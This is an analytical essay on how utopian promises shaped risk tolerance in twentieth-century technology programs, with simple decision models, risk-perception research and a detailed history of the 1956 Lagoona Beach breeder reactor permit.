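# How Utopian Visions Shaped Risk Tolerance in Large Technology Programs

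## What utopian visions and risk tolerance mean, and the four programs

Nuclear power, the space race, the Green Revolution in agriculture and the early internet were among the largest technology programs of the twentieth century. Their promoters offered the public visions of electricity too plentiful to ration, routine space travel, an end to famine and free communication across every border. All four programs also exposed people to new dangers, and the officials and engineers in charge had to decide how much danger and uncertainty to accept before going ahead. Whether the visions affected those decisions matters today because the heads of companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish similar ones.

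A utopian vision could raise or lower risk tolerance. An official who believes that a technology will end hunger may think skipping a test is justified, because every month of delay keeps food from people who need it. The same belief could also make the official more cautious, because one disaster might permanently turn the public against the technology and prevent it from delivering the promised future.

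Whether an extra safety test justifies its delay depends partly on whether the program would survive a serious accident. Suppose a program will yield benefits worth B a year for N years, and the test would take t years and lower the chance of a serious accident by r. Let H be the harm the accident does to its victims. Waiting forfeits t × B. If the program would survive the accident, the test is worth the wait only when r × H > t × B, so a larger promised benefit makes the test harder to justify. If the accident would end the program, the test also protects future benefits, and the condition becomes r × (N × B + H) > t × B. Dividing by B gives r × (N + H/B) > t. With fifty years of benefits in prospect, removing one percentage point of risk justifies half a year's delay even without counting the harm to victims, whatever the value of B. Officials may not have made this calculation, but it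 suggests that the size of the promised benefits matters less than whether the people in charge thought a single accident could end the program.

### Visions and imaginaries

A utopian vision, in these programs, is a public picture of a greatly improved future that, according to its promoters, a technology will make possible. The future need not be perfect, although some scholars require that. *Analyzing the Role of Values and Ideals* (Alleblas, 2024) defines a utopia as the blueprint of a society that has fully realized some ideal, and an ideal as a goal that people refuse to compromise and pursue without asking whether they can reach it. Few promoters of reactors or wheat varieties went further than promising abundance. But the stricter definition helps to explain why some projects keep their appeal even when the case for them no longer holds. Engineers and politicians have discussed a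 tidal barrage across the Severn Estuary, between Wales and England, since the 1880s. No one has built it, and every examination raises doubts about its costs and environmental effects, yet the idea remains politically attractive. Alleblas attributes this to entanglement, in which people find it hard to tell the end from the means once a project stands for an ideal.

A vision can also become part of how a country or company works. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and technology relate to political power, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for this. Their 2009 article on nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, *Containing the Atom*, tied the concept to nations. The term originally referred to "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that a nation's scientific and technological projects reflect (quoted in Nerlich 2015). Jasanoff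 revised the definition in 2015 to cover "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe they can attain through science and technology. The revision extended the concept beyond nation-states to companies, social movements and professional societies (Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, *Shaping the future*).

The difference between a vision and an imaginary is largely institutional. A speech can contain a utopian vision, but an imaginary needs a legislature, an agency or a firm to build that vision into budgets, statutes and routines. In an unusually literal case from South Korea, Jasanoff and Kim note that the constitution President Park Chung Hee issued in 1972 included a new article that called for encouraging science and technology to develop the national economy.

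An imaginary of this kind may affect safety by keeping people from considering some options. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, an analysis of essays by the heads of two AI companies, Barkett (2026) argues that a settled imaginary makes one future look necessary, so slower or differently governed alternatives are never debated. If that is right, a committee might never discuss postponement, and historians would find no refusal in its minutes. The theory is much less definite about particular decisions. In *Moralized Visions and Technological Design*, a dissertation on this connection, Alleblas (2026) finds it still unclear whether and how visions affect the design of technologies. We also cannot assume that every imaginary is utopian, and Alleblas finds that Jasanoff and Kim do not address this point.

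### How promises become obligations

The sociology of expectations, a field that took shape in the 1990s and 2000s, studies how claims about future technology affect the present, and it offers a more detailed mechanism. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) regard promises as a source of momentum, especially for technologies that have not yet reached the market and have no demonstrated practical use. According to Barkett's summary, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial by four of the field's main contributors, argues that promises attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which in turn make success more likely.

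Harro van Lente, one of the four, had already argued in *Promising technology* (1993), as his central claim, that promises turn into requirements. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the process as a cycle. Someone makes a promise, at first rather vague. Sponsors and researchers translate it into specific functions that the technology must perform, and those functions define a funded project with some protection from outside pressure. The project's results then feed the next round of promises. After a few rounds, an engineer who began with a hopeful possibility may have a specification to meet and a sponsor who expects delivery. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports a similar finding from research on the AI policies of China, the United States, France and Germany, where investments and promises create pressure to produce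 returns and deliver what was promised.

The French fast breeder reactor shows the cycle over four decades. A breeder uses the common isotope of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly waste, and can regenerate its own fuel. According to *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021), scientists from France's atomic energy agency returned from a 1954 visit to the United States convinced that this was the most promising nuclear technology, and won research funding by promising almost inexhaustible energy. A 24-megawatt experimental reactor opened in 1967, and a 250-megawatt demonstration reactor reached full power in March 1974. That same year, scientists and other experts began to object to the next and much larger plant, Superphénix, on health and environmental grounds. The government still approved construction in 1976, and officials answered the objections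 through the rest of the decade by repeating the promise of abundance. One speaker at broadcast hearings in 1980 called the breeder a "Liberty Tree" for his children and grandchildren.

Officials used this promise to answer safety criticism, a connection that most studies of rhetoric do not show. It does not establish that anyone left out a safeguard. The people inside the nuclear establishment who did most to slow the breeder were worried about its price. From 1976, officials whom Joly and Le Renard call "cost-benefiters" doubted that the breeder could ever compete with ordinary reactors, and their negotiations with the enthusiasts ended with the planned fleet being postponed.

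Obligations can also make a program more cautious. In the 1990s, promoters of genetically modified corn said that it would help feed ten billion people and that delay would harm the poor. In France, the recent outbreak of "mad cow disease" had made shoppers and supermarkets wary of new things in the food chain, and opponents of the corn took control of the discussion. The promise came to include new requirements, such as keeping pollen from passing between modified and ordinary fields, and these became strict enough to help keep the crop out of cultivation. The breeder's critics had no comparable support from shoppers and supermarkets.

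Joly and Le Renard conclude from their French cases that in the decades after the Second World War, people widely believed that tomorrow would be better than today and treated the known hazards of a new technology as "the price to pay". Critics argued from a weak position. Joly and Le Renard also describe a tension in any large promise. It must sound radically new to deserve support, but only experience makes it believable, so promoters have a reason to present a technology as proven before it is. French agricultural officials won farmers over to hybrid corn partly through side-by-side displays at village contests, which were highly persuasive but whose scientific quality was open to question. The cases are stylized histories of four technologies in one country, partly drawn from secondary sources, so they make the mechanism plausible without showing how common it was.

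Borup and Konrad suggest sorting visions by how much uncertainty they allow for and how well they can absorb new doubts. They observe that hopeful expectations outnumber fearful ones in most fields. A vision that includes its own dangers might affect engineers quite differently from one that omits them, even if both promise the same future.

### What counts as risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm, or how much unresolved doubt about safety, decision-makers accept before going ahead. Historians cannot measure an official's attitude directly, but they can infer it from decisions. The plainest sign is the odds of harm that officials accept. An agency that launches a crew at an estimated one-in-a-hundred chance of death tolerates more risk than one that holds out for one in a thousand. Often nobody has a credible estimate, and then the evidence that officials demand in advance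 is more revealing. For example, a regulator might require a full-scale test of a reactor's emergency cooling, or it might settle for calculations. What officials demand depends in turn on the burden of proof, the rule on whether promoters must show that a program is safe before it proceeds or critics must show that it is dangerous before it stops.

A program's designs and budgets show which safeguards it went without, such as an escape system, a greater distance from the nearest town or protective clothing for people who spray crops. Risk tolerance also depends on who would bear the harm. Astronauts volunteer knowing that rockets explode, while a family living downwind of a reactor has usually not agreed to the risk. If one program puts astronauts at risk and another puts such a family at the same risk, the second is in an important sense more tolerant of risk.

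A safety shortcut means skipping or weakening a test, safeguard or review that the program's own experts thought necessary. Relying on those experts' judgment guards against hindsight, because engineers who do not know of a danger are not tolerating it, however obvious it looks after the accident. The distinction is less clear when people avoid finding out about a danger, but refusing to pay for a study that the program's own staff requested counts as a shortcut.

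A considered choice to accept a danger is different again. Decision-makers may describe the hazard honestly, compare the alternatives, inform the people exposed and conclude that the benefit is worth the risk, and they may well be right. A hopeful vision can properly inform that choice by describing the expected benefits. The suspicion about utopian visions is instead that their promise lowers the threshold for accepting risk, so that people proceed despite doubts they would otherwise have insisted on settling.

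### The four programs

Civilian nuclear power in the United States grew out of the wartime bomb project. President Eisenhower gave the "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, and a 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, sponsored the program. It both promoted and licensed the industry until Congress abolished it in 1974. The promise was abundant, cheap electricity, but it also had a moral element. The Harvard STS Program, a research group on science, technology and society, describes the speech as an attempt to offset the atom's role in mass destruction. The main hazard was that a reactor without cooling could melt its fuel and spread radioactive material over the surrounding area.

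The American side of the space race began after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Congress created the space agency NASA the following year. In 1961 President Kennedy committed NASA to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and the Apollo program did so in July 1969. The Space Shuttle came with a more everyday promise, that spaceflight would become frequent and cheap. President Nixon approved it in 1972, and it flew from 1981 to 2011. In both programs the crews faced the gravest danger, from fire, explosion or the loss of the spacecraft.

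The Green Revolution started with a crop research program that the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, set up in Mexico in 1943. The Ford Foundation, the United States government and the governments of India, Pakistan and the Philippines joined in as the work spread to Asia in the 1960s. Plant breeders produced short, high-yielding wheat and rice that responded well to fertilizer and irrigation, and supporters promised to free poor countries from famine. The hazards built up slowly. They included pesticide poisoning, falling groundwater, reliance on a few varieties that might all be vulnerable to the same disease, and losses for farmers who could not afford the new inputs.

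The US Department of Defense's research agency funded the ARPANET, the internet's main ancestor, which connected its first computers in 1969. The National Science Foundation became the leading sponsor in the 1980s, and commercial operators took over the American backbone in 1995. Enthusiasts expected people to share knowledge freely and govern themselves online with little help from the state. The network's early designers mostly trusted its users, so the main hazard was that intruders, fraudsters and vandals could exploit that trust on a scale that grew as the network did.

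These hazards differ in whether a single failure can stop a program, which matters to the arithmetic above. A reactor or a spacecraft can fail publicly in a single afternoon and halt its program. Depleted wells and stolen passwords accumulate across many places and owners, and no single case was likely to stop the Green Revolution or the internet. If fear of a program-ending disaster makes hopeful people careful, the reactor and spacecraft programs should have been stricter than the other two.

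### Evidence that a vision affected a decision

All of these programs had a vision and took risks, so finding both together does not show that the vision shaped the risk-taking. The best evidence is minutes, internal letters or sworn testimony in which decision-makers give the vision's promise as their reason, for example by arguing against a test because it would delay the benefits or alarm the public. Private papers generally deserve more weight than speeches, because a speaker may be using the vision to justify a decision already made for other reasons. Barkett concedes a related limit of close reading, which can show how an essay works as rhetoric but not whether it persuades anyone.

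Timing is a second check. The promise has to come before the shortcut, and the evidence is stronger if officials become more willing to accept doubt as their public commitments grow. But rivalry, budgets and deadline pressure tend to grow in the same years, so timing alone seldom shows whether the promise led to the shortcut.

Comparison can help separate the possible explanations. The Harvard STS Program used comparison across countries as its method for studying imaginaries, and nuclear power suits this method well because the American state presented itself as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korea pursued "atoms for development". Comparison within one country can be just as informative. Secret weapons plants came with no public promise of a better future, so if they show the same shortcuts as power reactors, the vision explains little. Records of officials citing the promise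 as a reason to add a safeguard would be even more direct evidence against the suspicion that it encouraged shortcuts. Because there are so few programs, and no two are alike in hazard or sponsor, a comparison can make an explanation more or less credible but cannot test it as an experiment would. A case is strong only where the documents, dates and comparisons agree.

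## How expected benefits change judgments of risk

A large promised benefit can make people accept more risk in two ways. They may see the danger clearly and decide that the benefit is worth it, or the promise may lead them to underestimate the danger. Psychologists have looked for both effects in surveys and experiments, though mostly with members of the public.

### When waiting is the better choice

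B now stands for the total benefit of a successful program, instead of one year's benefit. A disaster would cause a loss of L and end the program before it produced any benefit. The chance of disaster is p0 if the program goes ahead now and p1 after further testing. Waiting for the tests reduces the benefit by a fraction d.

Going ahead now is worth (1 − p0)B − p0L on average, and waiting is worth (1 − p1)(1 − d)B − p1L. Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

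(p0 − p1)(B + L) > d(1 − p1)B.

The left side is the gain from testing, which lowers the chance of losing both B and L. The right side is the benefit lost to delay, which counts only if the program succeeds.

In a hypothetical program, a test would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 8%. A disaster would cause a loss of 100 and forfeit the benefit. If the benefit is also worth 100, the lower risk adds 10 to the expected value and the delay subtracts 7.6, so the program should test first. If the benefit is worth 1,000, the lower risk adds 55 and the delay subtracts 76, so the program should go ahead without the test. The decision changes at a benefit of about 192. An official who revised the expected benefit from 150 to 300 would therefore reverse the decision without having learned anything about the danger.

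If delay loses 4% of the benefit, however, waiting is better no matter how large B is. A disaster would also forfeit the benefit, so the test saves 5% of B on average, while delay loses only 3.8%. A larger B can justify skipping the test only when d is greater than (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1), which is about 5.3% here. If the program would survive the disaster, the test no longer protects the benefit, and going ahead is better for any B above 125, even when d is 4%.

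So a large benefit is not enough to justify haste. Delay must also destroy a substantial share of that benefit, and often it only postpones it. A power station that opens a year late still produces most of its electricity, whereas people who starve during a delay are a permanent loss, which helps explain why the argument against delay is strong in farming. The model also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so a decision can pass this test even if the people exposed to the danger receive very little of B.

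### Measuring how much risk a benefit buys

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had run a reactor business before becoming dean of engineering at UCLA, used public statistics to estimate how much risk people accept for a given benefit. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) assumes that society reaches an acceptable balance between the two by trial, error and correction, so the death rates of established activities show how much risk people will tolerate. Starr compared these rates with estimates of the money value of activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. He concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them.

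The data do not support a rule as exact as Starr's third-power rule, which would give a utopian vision great influence, especially since he applied it to benefits "real or imagined". In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's own figures and found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. The curve for involuntary risks rested on only three points after they removed natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would vanish without it. An equally reasonable method, based on the industry's output, gave about $100.

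Starr based part of his case on miners, whose wages appeared to rise with the danger of their work. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary labor. When they subtracted a basic rate of $2.00 an hour, the relationship between danger and the remaining pay became roughly linear. They still thought perceived benefit and accepted risk had some connection, but doubted that a simple formula could describe it.

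A more basic problem with using death rates to study visions is that they don't show what people believed about the danger when they accepted it. Starr acknowledged that authorities or dogma could influence public acceptance of involuntary risks. If a government has persuaded people that a technology is safe, the death rates reflect that persuasion rather than a considered public judgment.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues responded in 1978 by asking people directly. Members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands considered 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the benefits and others the risks, and all then said how many times safer each activity would have to be, or how many times riskier it could become, to reach an acceptable level of risk. The researchers divided the judged risk by that factor to calculate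 the acceptable risk. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, with correlations of 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Differences in benefit therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in acceptable risk.

In their review of this research, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein agree with Starr that people seem willing to tolerate higher risks from highly beneficial activities. But they disagree that tolerance otherwise depends mainly on whether people choose the risk. Familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also seem to matter. A new reactor would do badly on several of these counts, however much electricity its promoters offered.

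Even the modest correlation of 1978 may not be stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They found no significant correlation between benefit and acceptable risk in either group, and the small correlations were negative. Their participants ranked the 30 items in much the same order of risk and benefit as the earlier participants had, but differed in how much safer they wanted things to be. They rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and gave them a low score for benefit, yet asked for almost no reduction in the risk. They may have accepted that risk out of resignation, or because of a political view about who should regulate guns. Nuclear power scored well above average for benefit, but people still wanted it to be about two and a half times safer, and they dreaded it more than anything else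 on the list.

I would not lean heavily on either study, given such particular samples.

 

### How a promise can make a danger look smaller

Starr and Fischhoff studied people who accept a danger in return for a benefit. Other researchers have studied whether the benefit changes people's estimate of the danger. Risk and benefit tend to rise together in practice, because people abandon or ban dangerous activities that are of little use, but people often judge more beneficial activities to be less risky. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgments on their general feeling about a technology. Someone who likes nuclear power will therefore tend to rate it as both useful and safe. The researchers called this shortcut the affect heuristic; psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling of goodness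 or badness.

Their first experiment used time pressure because they reasoned that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items on seven-point scales. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the others could take as long as they liked. Within each person's ratings, the average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The difference was clearer across different people's ratings of the same item, where the average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

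The second experiment is closer to how a public vision works. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. Much like a promoter's speech from the 1950s, the text on the benefits of nuclear power described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity that would meet growing demand and contribute to national prosperity. If students weighed risk and benefit separately, reading this text should not have changed their judgments of risk.

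The average rating for whichever quality the text had not mentioned, risk or benefit, usually moved in the direction the theory predicted. For instance, a text describing nuclear power as low in risk lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. But individual reactions varied a great deal, and the texts changed the judgment they addressed in only half of the attempts. When they did, the other judgment moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

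*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger repeat of this experiment, using the same texts with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. As in the original, people who read about high benefits judged the risk to be lower, by about 0.6 of a point on the ten-point scale. People who read about low benefits did not judge the risk to be higher, although they did lower their view of the benefits. This asymmetry suggests that debunking a promise might not restore the caution the promise removed, but the experiment did not test this, since nobody read about high benefits first and low benefits afterward.

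Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither experiment establishes feeling as the cause. Readers may have reasoned that a technology with large benefits would probably not be so widely used if it were very dangerous. The distinction may matter less to a historian than the effect itself, because in either case people who are promised benefits lower their estimate of the danger without any new evidence about safety.

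In the waiting model, with a delay cost of 4%, waiting was better however large the promised benefit. A lower estimate of the risk can reverse that result. Suppose enthusiasm leads an official to halve both probabilities, to 5% before testing and 2.5% after it. At a benefit of 1,000, the test then appears to gain 27.5 while the delay costs 39, so an official who reasons correctly from these mistaken probabilities will favor going ahead.

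### Experiments with hopeful accounts of AI

A recent experiment on AI tested whether hopeful messages also change what people want governments to do. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the preregistered study, which used a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read a positive account of AI's effects on the environment and others read a negative one. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for government subsidies to adopt AI-enabled technology. The negative account increased support for regulation.

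This is direct evidence that a hopeful account of a technology can weaken the demand for rules. But it concerns energy and the environment, and people might respond differently to a technology that promises to cure diseases but risks catastrophe. People also gave their answers just after reading a message, so we don't know how long the change lasts.

Non-experimental surveys find a similar association. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 67.9% of respondents who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier saw it as an opportunity, and 14.6% saw it as a risk. Among those who strongly disagreed, more than 65% called it a risk. We cannot tell from these figures whether hope made people see less risk, or whether people who already felt safe found it easier to be hopeful.

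Hopeful people do not necessarily oppose regulation, either. In a poll described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive said that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. A person may want rules because the technology seems worth having. The waiting model allows for this kind of cautious hope when a disaster would forfeit the benefit.

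Stories about the far future might also affect safety by drawing attention away from present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi found that accounts of AI as a threat to human existence increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. Utopian accounts may work differently, and the result doesn't show whether such stories change which problems governments and funders focus on.

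### What surveys of the public leave out

The participants in these experiments had no real decision to make, answered within seconds or minutes, and would not be held responsible if they were wrong. Engineers have test data, months for analysis and colleagues who may object, which could all weaken the influence of a general impression. Slovic and colleagues found that experts' judgments of risk closely follow technical estimates of annual deaths and depend much less on dread. Individual habits of thought may also matter. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020), Skagerlund and colleagues linked the inverse relationship between risk and benefit to differences in cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before accepting it.

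Expertise helps most when there is a record to consult. Thousands of people die in car crashes each year, so experts can estimate the risk from data. A new type of reactor or spacecraft has almost no such record, so its engineers have to rely on judgment, and estimates can differ widely. Space Shuttle managers put the odds of losing a vehicle near 1 in 100,000, while some engineers put them near 1 in 100.

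Officials also differ from survey participants because they may have made the promise themselves. A student in Oregon only read a paragraph about abundant electricity, while the head of an agency may have written the speech, defended it before a legislature and hired people who believed it. That experience could leave an official far more convinced than any experiment could, or fully aware of which of its claims are exaggerated. Surveys of the public cannot show which of these happens. They are more informative about the pressure that officials face, since voters who think a technology is safe have little reason to demand another test.

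If officials knowingly traded safety for benefits, their private papers should contain memos that describe the danger and argue for accepting it. If hope distorted their judgment, their private estimates of the danger should have fallen as enthusiasm grew, without new test results to explain the change. A private estimate much worse than the public one suggests that officials deliberately misstated the danger.

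### Optimism and misstatement in large projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure and shrink with experience. They concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval.

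Flyvbjerg's later work gives more weight to sincere optimism. Planners who think only about the details of their own project tend to imagine it going well and neglect how similar projects turned out. They are more likely to misstate forecasts deliberately when several projects compete for the same money and the one with the most attractive forecast wins. For both problems, Flyvbjerg recommends basing forecasts on the record of comparable completed projects. Promoters of utopian programs can easily reject that comparison because they usually claim that their programs are unprecedented.

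Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that selection alone can produce a one-sided pattern of errors, even if no one lied or was unusually hopeful. Officials who approve the projects with the best forecasts will disproportionately choose those whose forecasts happened to err on the favorable side. The same could happen with safety, since an agency that approves the designs with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick some whose estimates are too low, even if every engineer was honest. Flyvbjerg's data show that officials' forecasts can be badly one-sided, but because the data concern budgets and not accidents, they don't show that safety estimates were.

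The economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating difficulties could be useful. *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967) drew on development projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill at Karnaphuli in what was then East Pakistan. The mill depended on nearby bamboo forests, and soon after it opened the bamboo flowered and died. Its operators found bamboo elsewhere and began experimenting with other plants. Hirschman thought that people underestimate their own ingenuity as well as the obstacles ahead, so if they foresaw all the trouble, they might never begin a project they could rescue.

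Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this idea on 2,062 projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). By their measure, unexpected benefits made up for unexpected costs in only about a fifth of cases. Lavagnon Ika, who studies development projects, objected that comparing forecasts with results misses the problem-solving that Hirschman had described. The objection has some force, since a project can miss its forecast and still be worth having. But even on the most generous reading, Hirschman's argument requires that people survive the unexpected problem and have time to respond. The mill's operators could look for more bamboo, and programmers can often repair a flaw after an intruder finds it, but the crew of a burning spacecraft has no time to fix the problem.

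## Licensing reactors before safety questions were settled

Hirschman expected people to solve unforeseen problems once a project was under way. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a similar expectation in the 1950s, when it let companies start building reactors before they had answered important safety questions. Its officials gave the promise of nuclear power as a reason, but rivalry with other countries and pressure from Congress also pushed them to allow this.

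### The promise and the 1954 Act

In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee that atomic power "can cure as well as kill". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists some of the uses that Newsweek reported, from large power stations to atomic cars and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep people warm in winter. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower said that the atom's destructive force could become "a great boon, for the benefit of all mankind". The following year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that nuclear power could provide electricity "too cheap to meter".

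Strauss's phrase is poor evidence of what officials expected. Walker and Wellock, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Commission's safety work, call it a flight of fancy that represented neither the Commission's view nor the industry's. Companies knew that reactors would cost much more to build and run than fossil fuel plants. Officials did widely share the more modest belief that nuclear power would eventually be a great benefit, and they expressed it when they discussed safety.

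The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the nuclear power industry to private companies and made its growth a national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote and regulate the industry while continuing to make nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties proved incompatible in a single agency, and that the Commission gradually lost credibility on safety because it gave priority to weapons and promotion.

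Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power's benefit to mankind would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" (stopped at birth). He cited the size of the benefit as a reason to limit safety rules. Libby objected only to unnecessary rules, but nobody yet knew which rules were necessary, because engineers had little data on how radiation affected reactor materials or how water reacted with uranium inside a reactor. An official who saw excessive regulation as the main danger was likely to resolve such doubts in the industry's favor.

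The Commission licensed reactors in two steps. It granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. Once the plant was built, the company had to show that the plant met all safety requirements before loading fuel. The company therefore formally bore the burden of proof, but it could spend years and millions of dollars on construction before having to meet it.

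### The breeder at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a sodium-cooled fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo.

Engineers had very little experience with breeder reactors, and some of it was bad. In November 1955, the core of a small government breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom* that scientists were studying the nuclear reaction's tendency to speed up as the core grew hotter, which makes a reactor hard to control. An operator misunderstood a signal and began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. The accident took about two seconds. The scientists later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat.

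The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the company's plans. In a letter of 6 June 1956, its members unanimously agreed that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could operate at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. They wanted a clear demonstration that the Idaho problem could not occur in the new design and better evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted. They also urged the Commission to speed up its own breeder research. The most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site first.

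Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the panel's work on the breeder, was more optimistic. But he warned that new reactors always produced surprises, some of them in matters of "apparently trivial detail" that still affected safety. He thought the panel should give the most conservative assessment and let the commissioners decide, given the program's national importance, "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept".

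Brooks was describing a considered choice to accept a danger, which requires telling the people exposed to it. The Commission tried to keep the panel's letter private. On 28 June Strauss defended the pace of private development before a congressional subcommittee and said he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the company did not yet have a permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the letter's conclusions aloud while asking the subcommittee for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, then requested the full letter. The Commission sent it but asked the committee to keep it confidential, and the committee returned it rather than agree. The Commission also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It released the letter in October, two months after approving the permit.

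By then the company had promised to run many of the tests the panel wanted. Harold Price, head of the licensing staff, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on the known safety problems and disagreed only about the chances of solving them. In early August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a permit, with Murray opposed and the fifth member, the mathematician John von Neumann, seriously ill. They added the word "conditional" to the permit to emphasize that the company would have to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor.

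Harold Vance, a former car-company executive, explained the majority's reasoning. He said that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied that the plant met reasonable safety requirements. In this case, however, waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program", and he thought the chances of resolving the safety questions were very good. Historians seldom find such direct evidence of why officials went ahead despite unresolved doubts.

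The commissioners may not have overruled their experts. The panel's objections were about operating the reactor, and Brooks said he did not know whether the Commission should allow construction. After the vote, the panel's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he did not think the Commission had gone against the panel's advice.

Faith in nuclear power does not explain how the commissioners divided, either. Murray had warned of a "nuclear power race" in 1953 and was the only commissioner to support a bill for a large government reactor program. The majority had also committed themselves to showing that private companies could develop reactors quickly, and Walker and Wellock argue that their desire for visible progress outweighed the panel's doubts. The vision that mattered most in this vote may have been a successful demonstration program, a much narrower goal than a world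 of abundant energy.

### The courts and the fuel melt

Three labor unions with members in the Detroit and Toledo area challenged the permit, partly over safety and partly because they favored public power and disliked the Commission's reliance on private utilities. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for them by two votes to one, holding that the Commission had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation.

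The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve some problems during construction, so the Commission could postpone its definitive safety finding. The Court did not consider whether this reactor was safe. Its ruling also protected two-step licensing for later plants, including those at the center of the emergency cooling disputes of the 1970s.

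Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Judge Warren Burger had rejected a similar argument in the lower court because he did not believe the Commission would approve an unsafe plant to rescue its investors.

Douglas's concern does not depend on the Commission being dishonest. Suppose a plant costs K to build and provides a benefit B if it runs safely, while an accident would forfeit that benefit and cause additional harm L. If the chance of an accident is p, building the plant is worthwhile only when

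(1 − p)B − pL > K.

The highest acceptable chance of an accident is therefore (B − K)/(B + L). After construction, the company has already spent K and cannot recover it by leaving the plant idle, so the limit rises to B/(B + L). If the benefit B is 100, the construction cost K is 80 and the harm L is 400, the limit goes from 4% to 20%. A regulator who weighs costs and benefits correctly could therefore approve a finished plant that was too dangerous to be worth starting. A fixed safety standard would prevent this, but the Commission had few such standards and judged each reactor individually.

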